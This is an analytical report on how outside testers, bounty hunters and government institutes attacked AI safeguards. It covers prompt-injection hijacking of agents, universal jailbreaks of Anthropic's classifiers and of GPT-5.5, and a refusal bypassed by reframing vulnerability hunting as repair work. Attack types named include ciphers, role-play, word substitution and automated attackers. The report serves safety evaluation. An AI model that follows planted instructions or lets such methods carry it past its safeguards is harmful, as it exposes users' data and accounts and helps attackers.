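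CAISI published experiments on hijacking in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then devised new attacks for this model, developing them on some office tasks and measuring them on others. Their best attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks, which they had not been designed for.

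Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. CAISI tried to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks, and on average succeeded 57 per cent of the time with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. The agent must have resisted some tasks far more consistently than others, since an independent 57 per cent chance on every attempt at each task would have made success almost certain within 25 attempts.

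To defend ChatGPT Agent against such attacks, OpenAI had trained the model to ignore planted instructions and added filters that it could update quickly. The agent asked the user before making a purchase or sending an email, and on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, it paused if the user stopped watching. The company also disabled ChatGPT's memory and restricted what the agent's code could fetch from the internet.

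When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent's model without these other protections, it ignored 95 per cent of irrelevant planted instructions while using its visual browser. It resisted 67 per cent of attacks that told it to find private data and send it out. That was lower than the 75 per cent scored by the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. VentureBeat presented the result as an improvement because it compared it with the 58 per cent scored by an older version of Operator.

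### Two harmless flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI's team used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. The team included specialists in conventional computer security and AI agents. They found two previously unknown security flaws, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help.

CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, the team found that it could get round those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI.

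OpenAI has not described the flaws in detail, but such a combination can work roughly like a break-in at an office building. A broken lock on an inner door may not matter much if guards stop every stranger at the entrance, but it does matter if a stranger can send a letter that persuades an employee to open the door. An agent is like that employee because it is already inside the user's session and can reach things that an outsider can't.

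The finished attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI does not say how many trials the success rate is based on, or whether it looked for signs that anyone else had used the flaws. Even a much lower rate would have been serious, because an attacker who plants instructions on a busy web page can reach many agents and doesn't need to succeed with any particular one.

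CAISI's first judgement is a warning about grading flaws separately, because a tester who did so could reasonably have called each one minor. A conventional security tester might not have thought of hijacking the agent, and a jailbreak specialist might never have looked for the software flaws.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. UK AISI and OpenAI had worked on the biological safeguards for about three months, and at the end the testers could still beat them with enough skill and effort. Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of defect. Engineers can remove the specific cause of a software flaw, and fixing one flaw is enough to stop an attack that depends on a chain of them. A biological safeguard has to judge an unlimited variety of requests, including new ones that attackers keep inventing.

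OpenAI does not say which part of the attack it blocked, or whether CAISI tried the attack again afterwards. If the company fixed only the two software flaws, the agent could still have been vulnerable to hijacking, which no developer can fully prevent. In 2026, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who finds another software flaw like those CAISI found therefore has a good chance of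 finding a hijacking method to combine with it.

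## Contracted experts, red-team firms and bug bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic also pay specialists and AI testing firms outside government to attack their safeguards, and they offer prizes for successful jailbreaks. The developer usually decides what counts as a successful attack, and its definition can change the result considerably.

### Sixteen biologists

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI recruited 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who test its models. Each had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had red-teamed earlier OpenAI models. They used a pre-release version of the website, with the model's trained refusals and early versions of the monitors in place.

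OpenAI gave the testers a choice of scoring rubrics, which are checklists of the information a dangerous answer would contain. The rubrics reflected the routes to a biological weapon that OpenAI had identified. The testers tried to score as high as they could, and submitted any group of conversations they judged unsafe when taken together. Considering conversations as a group accounted for attackers who collect information piece by piece, which a test of single answers would miss.

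The specialist testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology. Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal risk threshold, so at least 94 that the testers considered unsafe fell below it. The testers may have been quick to call a conversation unsafe, or OpenAI may have set the threshold too high. The system card includes neither the rubrics nor the threshold, so outsiders can't tell which.

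OpenAI resolved all 16 cases before release, either by changing its moderation or the product, or by deciding on review that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many it fixed and how many it allowed. If it allowed most of them, the rubrics were probably awarding points for harmless information, but if it fixed most of them, the product still had real gaps when the specialists started work. OpenAI also does not say how many hours the 16 specialists worked.

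### Anthropic's first classifier bounty

Anthropic announced a bug bounty for its unreleased classifiers in the summer of 2024 and ran it through HackerOne. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus graded most applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 became active. Over two months, they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000.

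To earn the bounty, a participant had to get answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues justify this strict requirement by what a novice would need from a model to build a weapon. The answers would have to be reliable, because a novice can't check them. They would also have to be detailed and cover nearly every step, so a jailbreak that worked on only two of the ten questions would leave out most of what the novice needs.

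A language model graded the answers. The researchers first collected answers from a helpful-only model and turned them into a rubric for each question. The grader then counted how many points on the rubric a hunter's answer contained. The answer passed if

score of the hunter's answer ≥ ½ × average score of the helpful-only answers.

For example, if the helpful-only answers contained ten points on average, a hunter needed five. Hunters knew how the safeguards were arranged, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

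Anthropic received 113 reports and excluded 28, mostly because they did not apply or attacked the wrong subject. None of the other 85 contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report had more than five answers, and the best hunter reached six across several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

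The figure of more than 3,000 hours of effort by the hunters, reported in the paper's summary, is the low end of an estimate. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each hunter used the system and calibrated the count with a survey of 69 hunters. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The hunters may have overestimated their own hours, which would make all these figures too high.

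Many of the partial successes were scored too highly. Some hunters reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and the general answer still earned points. Others got very long answers that mentioned enough of the right topics to pass. The researchers concluded that hunters had mostly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers.

Anthropic also excluded a report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The hunter had benefited from a software error that let users see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, and Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier had made the right decision. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the result would still have been useful to a real attacker. The prototype also blocked too much ordinary traffic to be sold, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence about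 a product that customers could use.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count may leave out those who tried that level and failed.

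Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. These late successes are a good reason to be careful with any claim that testers "found nothing" in a fixed period.

Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had a universal jailbreak. It called another's borderline, because the participant had fed parts of the last answer to the model and made substantial changes to the method for some other questions. The other two participants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal, but they would still have given an attacker detailed answers to all eight questions. The definition is meant to identify methods likely to work on further questions, which matters more to an attacker with a long project than to one who needs only eight answers.

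The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and substituting harmless words for dangerous ones. The two government institutes found several of these kinds of weakness in later versions of the classifiers. Members of the public had found the general types of attack in a week, although the later versions were probably harder to beat.

Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer passed, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts. However, a criminal has more than a week and may keep a working method secret. The grader also refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that a better grader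 would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of all submissions.

The contest began without prize money, but two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 to the four winners, or about $15 per hour worked by all participants, most of whom received nothing. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* mentions critics who objected that Anthropic was crowdsourcing its security work.

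### Bounties on the later versions

Anthropic returned to invited bug hunters for its next bounties. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. When that programme closed in May 2025, the participants moved on to testing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it limited the number of participants so that it could give them prompt feedback.

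Cunningham and colleagues compare results for four versions of the classifiers. They call an attack "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and "universal" if it does so for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
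| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Finished system, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak now takes a lot of work to find. The evidence that the finished system is better than the oldest one is weaker, because hunters made 198,000 attempts on the finished system and 695,000 on the oldest. They found four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version, so at the same rate they would be expected to find about 1.1 in the finished one. If finds are random and independent, the chance of finding none would be e^−1.1, or about one in three, even if Anthropic had made no improvement.

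Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two versions it raised the top reward to $35,000, paid a bonus for more detailed answers and cut rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also gave hunters practice questions with their rubrics. The practice material should have helped them, but the lower rewards gave them less reason to report an attack that answered six questions out of eight. Such an attack counts as high-risk in the comparison, so the new payments alone could have reduced the number of high-risk attacks reported. The researchers don't estimate the size of either effect.

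The two-stage classifier is the clearest example of what a bounty can miss. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty did. The bounty result accurately described what those hunters had achieved but was misleading about whether a universal jailbreak existed.

OpenAI defines success more narrowly in its own bounties. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten biological and chemical questions in a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. For its GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI (2025) also required that the winning prompt not trigger its moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five.

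These rules exclude some realistic attacks. A method that triggers moderation can't earn the full reward, although a criminal with spare accounts might accept a few flags. A method that leads the model towards an answer over a long conversation would also have trouble qualifying as a single prompt, although OpenAI designed its safeguards with that kind of persistence in mind. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial success at its discretion, so bounty hunters can't know in advance how much they would receive.

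In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned these occasional contests into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the earlier rules covered every prompt, model answer, finding and message. A successful bug hunter therefore needs OpenAI's permission to tell anyone else about the finding.

### What the firms test

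OpenAI employed several outside organisations on ChatGPT Agent, and most of the work it describes was capability testing. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, used a helpful-only version. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning it by hand. They found it better than earlier models at handling several parts of a complicated task in one request.

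Partway through SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after one short step of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A firm that tests a live service needs the developer to tell it about such changes, or it may mistake a temporary fault for a lack of ability.

SecureBio's experts had also helped review OpenAI's account of how somebody might make a biological weapon. This probably made their tests more relevant, but it meant that SecureBio was not a fully independent check on whether OpenAI had identified the right dangers.

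FAR.AI, which also publishes its own ranking of developers' safeguards, tested the protections themselves. In 40 hours over two weeks, its staff found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. They warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that an attacker who defeated this monitoring might defeat the whole system. They still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models they had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI summarized both the warning and the favorable comparison in its system card.

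Several cybersecurity organisations, which OpenAI does not name, tried to plant malicious instructions in material the agent would read. OpenAI did not publish their attacks or the resulting fixes, to avoid helping attackers. The released product still contained the two software flaws that CAISI later combined with a hijacking attack. OpenAI does not say whether it had asked the organisations to look for ordinary software flaws, so the presence of these two does not show that they did poor work.

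Anthropic gives less detail about the firms it used. It thanks Gray Swan, another red-teaming company called Haize Labs, and the British institute for attacking other prototypes of its classifiers, but does not publish what they found. Some Haize Labs staff also co-wrote Sharma and colleagues' paper. They had a close view of the system and shared credit with Anthropic for its success.

### Gray Swan's competitions

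Gray Swan also runs public contests in which anyone can attack AI agents for prizes. One that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 was the largest public red-teaming contest up to then. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800. Researchers from Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

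The participants attacked agents in 44 invented settings with simulated tools. An attack succeeded if the agent broke the rules of its setting. In one example, a participant persuaded an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Most of the rules were unrelated to weapons, and the contest did not test the classifiers and account bans that help protect a commercial chatbot. The 62,000 successes show that agents can't reliably follow their instructions under attack, but they don't measure how often somebody could get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's biological safeguards.

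Attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time when attackers hid instructions in material the agent read, compared with 5.7 per cent when they typed to it directly. Every model broke every kind of rule at least once. The Claude models were the most resistant, and larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

Success rates from such contests depend heavily on what the organisers divide by. The 62,000 successes are about 3.4 per cent of all attempts, but the paper gives an average rate of 12.7 per cent, calculated over user sessions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants held 271,588 conversations with agents and submitted 67,634 of them for judgement, usually after seeing that the attack looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of the conversations and 12.8 per cent of the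 submissions. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so those agents may have behaved differently from the ones customers use.

Gray Swan has since held the contests regularly, running six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 with the British and American institutes and several large developers, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection and other developers are also paying for a three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them, which would remove one of the main limits of the 2025 contest.

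OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the 2025 contest along with UK AISI, and Gray Swan still published a paper in which all their models failed. Publication was easier because the British and American institutes oversaw the judging, their human experts could hear appeals against the automated judges, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Every developer's models failed, so no sponsor had to explain a failure that its competitors had avoided, although the published rates showed which developers had done better.

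### Whether paying for attacks is a good idea

A private contract offers fewer protections than Gray Swan's contest. The developer chooses the questions, often decides afterwards which findings count, and may hire the firm again, so a firm that wants more work has a reason to soften its findings. None of the cases here contains evidence that a firm did so, but outsiders would find this hard to detect because the developer usually publishes the only account. OpenAI's system card does not give the contract terms, so readers can't tell whether FAR.AI or SecureBio could have published a damaging result that OpenAI preferred to leave out.

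Bounty hunters have the opposite incentive, because they earn more when the safeguard does worse. But they look only for the failures a bounty pays for. Anthropic's first classifier bounty, for example, would have paid nothing for a reliable way to get help with computer attacks, or for the discovery that the classifiers were blocking harmless chemistry.

The contracted biologists reported excessive caution, and they could also judge whether an answer would work, whereas Anthropic's automated grader gave points to answers that mentioned the right subjects without explaining how to do anything. In OpenAI's tests, seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only ChatGPT Agent. They rated it highly but noticed wrong details that could delay a person with some laboratory experience by months. Very few people can judge whether answers about dangerous viruses would work,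 and a developer that needs them before a launch will usually have to pay them.

Paid testing is also fast. FAR.AI needed two weeks, and the public demonstration gathered 3,700 hours of work in one week. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 21 months to do as much. Having many participants also helps, because people try different things. Of the 339 people Anthropic counted, only four got through every level, and a developer that had hired ten of the 339 at random would probably have missed all four.

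Secrecy also has a practical justification. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and a company is unlikely to let strangers attack an unreleased product if they can publish whatever they find the next day. These reasons support delaying publication more than banning it permanently. A non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings and has no published end date also protects the developer from embarrassment long after it has fixed the problems.

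Developers can now generate much of the volume of attacks themselves. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve its defences against them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks alongside its external testing. Automated attackers compete directly with bounty hunters, who contribute mainly by trying many different attacks. Replacing the biologists with automated systems would raise a different problem, because OpenAI would be relying on its own systems to judge how much its model had revealed.

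## GPT-5.5: a jailbreak found in six hours and a repair nobody could check

UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 concerned biological weapons. In April 2026 the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping people with hacking, and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the result because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April without that check.

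OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, is the earliest account. The institute published its own post a week later, on 30 April. Judging by the summary in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the two accounts agree about the jailbreak, the updates and the missing check. That is unusual, since most of what the public knows about the institute's 2025 tests comes from the companies.

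### What the model could do

The institute measures hacking ability partly on simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, an AI agent starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers to reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the only earlier model to finish, had succeeded in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two, because 2 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. OpenAI had given GPT-5.5's result as 1 in 10 in its system card, but later adopted the institute's figure.

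The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute concluded that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it was inside them.

For these capability tests, OpenAI gave the institute a version of the model with reduced refusals, so the result probably reflects what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on its safeguards to block the most dangerous uses, so a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 mattered more.

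### Telling attackers from defenders

Hacking is harder to police than biological weapons because defenders ask for the same help as attackers. A company's security staff, for example, look for weaknesses so they can repair them. A group of advisers that OpenAI consulted wanted vulnerability research to remain available to people working on their own systems, on open-source software or in a laboratory, but a model usually cannot check who owns a system.

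OpenAI therefore distinguishes between users as well as requests. Professionals who pass its checks can get more help through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI began blocking everyone else from running large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and from chaining several weaknesses into one attack. Someone using a stolen professional account would get round these limits without a jailbreak. OpenAI told individual members with the most permissive access to turn on stronger account security from 1 June 2026.

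The other layers, including trained refusals, two-stage monitoring and account reviews, follow the design of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI can watch an account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it or ban it.

On deliberately difficult examples drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's hacking policy 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. On invented examples the two models did about equally well. The examples include legitimate requests, so the lower score could mean that GPT-5.5 refused too little or too much. Either way, refusal training had not improved along with the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI was relying more on its other safeguards.

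### The attack

The red team led by Davies carried out the attack, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The jailbreak got forbidden content in response to every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied. It also worked in "multi-turn agentic settings", where the model pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results.

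The agent tasks are the most worrying part of the result, because a jailbreak has to be much more reliable to hold up over a long task than to extract a single answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would face increasing effort and worse results. If a method gets past the safeguards 95 per cent of the time on each turn, its chance of completing 100 turns without a block is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. An attacker can retry a blocked step, but each block gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

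Because the testers used OpenAI's own queries, the company could not object that its policy allowed what they had asked for. But OpenAI did not publish the number of queries, and "all" means little without it. If a method works on all of 10 randomly chosen queries, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 queries, the figure would be 97 per cent. OpenAI also does not say whether the testers developed the jailbreak on the same queries they used to measure it. In its 2024 tests, the institute used separate queries for development and measurement.

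OpenAI reports that the answers broke its rules but not whether they were correct. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. The published accounts do not show that a jailbroken GPT-5.5 could have completed the simulated network attack, because the institute measured the model's ability and its safeguards separately.

### The missing check

OpenAI made "several updates to the safeguard stack" after the institute reported the jailbreak, but it does not describe them or say that they stopped the attack. To test whether they did, the institute needed a copy of the system set up exactly as customers would use it. Something was wrong with the copy OpenAI provided, and OpenAI has not explained what. Even a small difference could have made a retest useless. For example, if one filter was off by mistake, a successful attack would not have shown whether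 the same attack worked on the real product.

The Decoder reported that the problem was in the deployed version, which would mean the public product was misconfigured. OpenAI's wording refers only to the version it gave the institute.

OpenAI also hired unnamed outside red-teamers to attack the same safeguards, including on long agent tasks. It reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". The institute's jailbreak came from a different test, so this doesn't show that the final version blocked it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) omits the qualification, which makes OpenAI's claim seem broader than it was.

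Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision alone. He accepts that the updated safeguards may have worked, and that monitoring and bans add protection. His point about verification is hard to dispute. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed at launch both the jailbreak and the missing check on the repair, when it could have mentioned only the campaigns that went well.

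OpenAI could also have delayed the release until the institute had a working copy, and it does not explain why it didn't. The institute has no regulatory power, so it could not have required a delay. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested ChatGPT Agent, had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 April, three weeks before launch. OpenAI gives no dates for the institute's work, so outsiders can't tell whether the configuration problem appeared weeks before launch or on the last day. In August 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-5 while it was still patching a jailbreak that the institute had found.

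There is no public evidence of a later retest. The institute's post still described the final version as unverified a week after the release, and OpenAI had not changed its paragraph by 31 May. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 covers the institute's work on the new model but mentions no retest of the old one's safeguards. By late November, none of the later titles on UK AISI's blog had announced one.

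Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, the testers could have tried their jailbreak on the public product without a special copy from OpenAI. So the configuration problem explains why nobody had checked the repair at launch, but not why no result had appeared seven months later. The institute may have retested privately, since it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

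### What six hours measures

The test showed that the version the institute attacked had a universal jailbreak, which a skilled team could find in less than a working day. The final version probably had one too. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tried, and The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. A retest would have been most useful for measuring how much harder the updates made an attack.

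Six hours is a poor guide to how long somebody else would need. Davies's team had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards since May 2025, and GPT-5.5's monitors used the same two-stage design as ChatGPT Agent's. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the private red-teamers it regularly employs do not start from scratch with each new model, and the same must be true of the institute. A criminal group would first have to learn what the testers already knew, but its next attack would then be quicker too.

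Davies calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". In his December talk, he said the team broke one model in 10 minutes because they already knew a public attack that worked on it. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents this difference as evidence that the strongest safeguards are improving.

One success also says little about how long a jailbreak usually takes to find. If the testers had the same chance of success in every hour, finding one after six hours would be compatible with an average search time of anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours, at the 95 per cent confidence level. OpenAI does not say whether "six hours of expert red-teaming" means six hours of one person's work or six hours on the clock, which for a team of four would be 24 hours of labour.

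The total may not include computer time either. The New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts break another chatbot, which the newspaper did not name, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. The institute had published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks two months before GPT-5.5 came out. If the team used something similar on GPT-5.5, it could have made a very large number of attempts with six hours of human work.

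OpenAI doesn't say whether its account reviews and bans applied to the testers, or whether they could read the monitor's reasoning. It had switched off bans and shared the reasoning for the 2025 tests, so it may well have done the same here. If so, the testers took six hours to get past the refusals and monitors with no risk of a ban and unusually good information about why each attempt failed. Thousands of failed attempts from an outsider's ordinary account would be conspicuous, and OpenAI might also move the account to stricter blocking partway through, so that a method developed under the old settings no longer worked.

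As with the 2025 jailbreaks, these obstacles matter less once somebody has a finished method. Account reviews depend partly on the monitors, so a jailbreak that makes the monitors classify a conversation as harmless may also keep the account below the threshold for review. OpenAI also uses other signals about accounts, and a person running a long attack might still stand out by the volume or pattern of use. It would have been useful for the institute to carry out long tasks with its finished jailbreak from ordinary accounts and measure how long OpenAI took to notice, but OpenAI reported no such test for GPT-5.5.

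## Claude Fable 5: a partner's report and a government order

The US government did not intervene when OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 without an outside check of its fix. Seven weeks later, it intervened against Anthropic over what appears to have been a narrower finding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within two days Amazon's researchers had found a way around its safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the Department of Commerce issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved classifier.

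Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, but limits Mythos 5, which has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. If Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days so that its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

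### Testing before the launch

Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the design Anthropic introduced in January 2026, with a probe in front of a stronger classifier. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long, multi-step agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

To test the system, Anthropic (2026) wrote offensive tasks, such as building ransomware, exploiting a software flaw or breaking into a target system. It made them easy enough that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, so if an attacker couldn't get Fable 5 to finish one, the safeguards were the likely reason.

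Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, that its own staff, private firms, UK AISI and the US government had between them done thousands of hours of red-teaming before the launch. The system card includes results from all of these groups except the US government.

UK AISI describes its findings there in its own words. Its testers received the final launch version of the safeguards, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days they extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes got the model through several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model through a complete long task, but they were modifying the attack and thought the changes might succeed. They were still testing when Anthropic released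 the model. Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Fable 5 looks harder to break than GPT-5.5, for which UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak that also worked on agent tasks. But the institute warned against such comparisons because it had little time to test Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", in effect admitting that a very good team would probably get through eventually. The institute's progress was in line with that forecast.

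Anthropic announced that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Nearly all of those hours went into a public bounty contest, run with Gray Swan, in which participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and not Fable 5. Anthropic had fitted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. By 5 June the participants had made about 100,000 attempts, and two had succeeded, each at a single task with some legitimate uses.

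A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. At the public contest's success rate of two in 100,000, the expected number of successes would have been 0.04, so the private result adds almost nothing to the public one. Participants in both contests could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

Anthropic built its own automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker broke each task into smaller pieces, could rewind the conversation, and had up to 400 turns to work on a target. With each model's normal safeguards in place, it completed 73 per cent of a set of short tasks against Opus 4.7, 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent against Fable 5. This is the best published evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessors'.

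Most of the firms also worked on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, using a method that took five days to adapt to the launch settings. Another five days with an automated technique produced no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. A partner Anthropic does not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests to Fable 5, and none worked. Within hours, UK AISI's testers developed their own jailbreak and got answers to similar requests, so resistance to publicly known jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

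A fourth firm, ALICE, also could not complete any of the tasks, but it noticed that the safeguards were inconsistent on borderline requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Amazon's researchers found such a case as soon as the model went on sale.

### What Amazon found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had a strong financial reason not to damage the launch. Its researchers' report is not public. The available descriptions come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

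According to Moussouris, the researchers asked Claude models to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it did the job when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Anthropic's first account mentioned only that the method had identified a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may be describing the same thing from the defender's side. A test that confirms a repair usually has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired program, so it can also demonstrate the flaw. An attacker could try to develop such a test into an attack on people who have not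 installed the patch.

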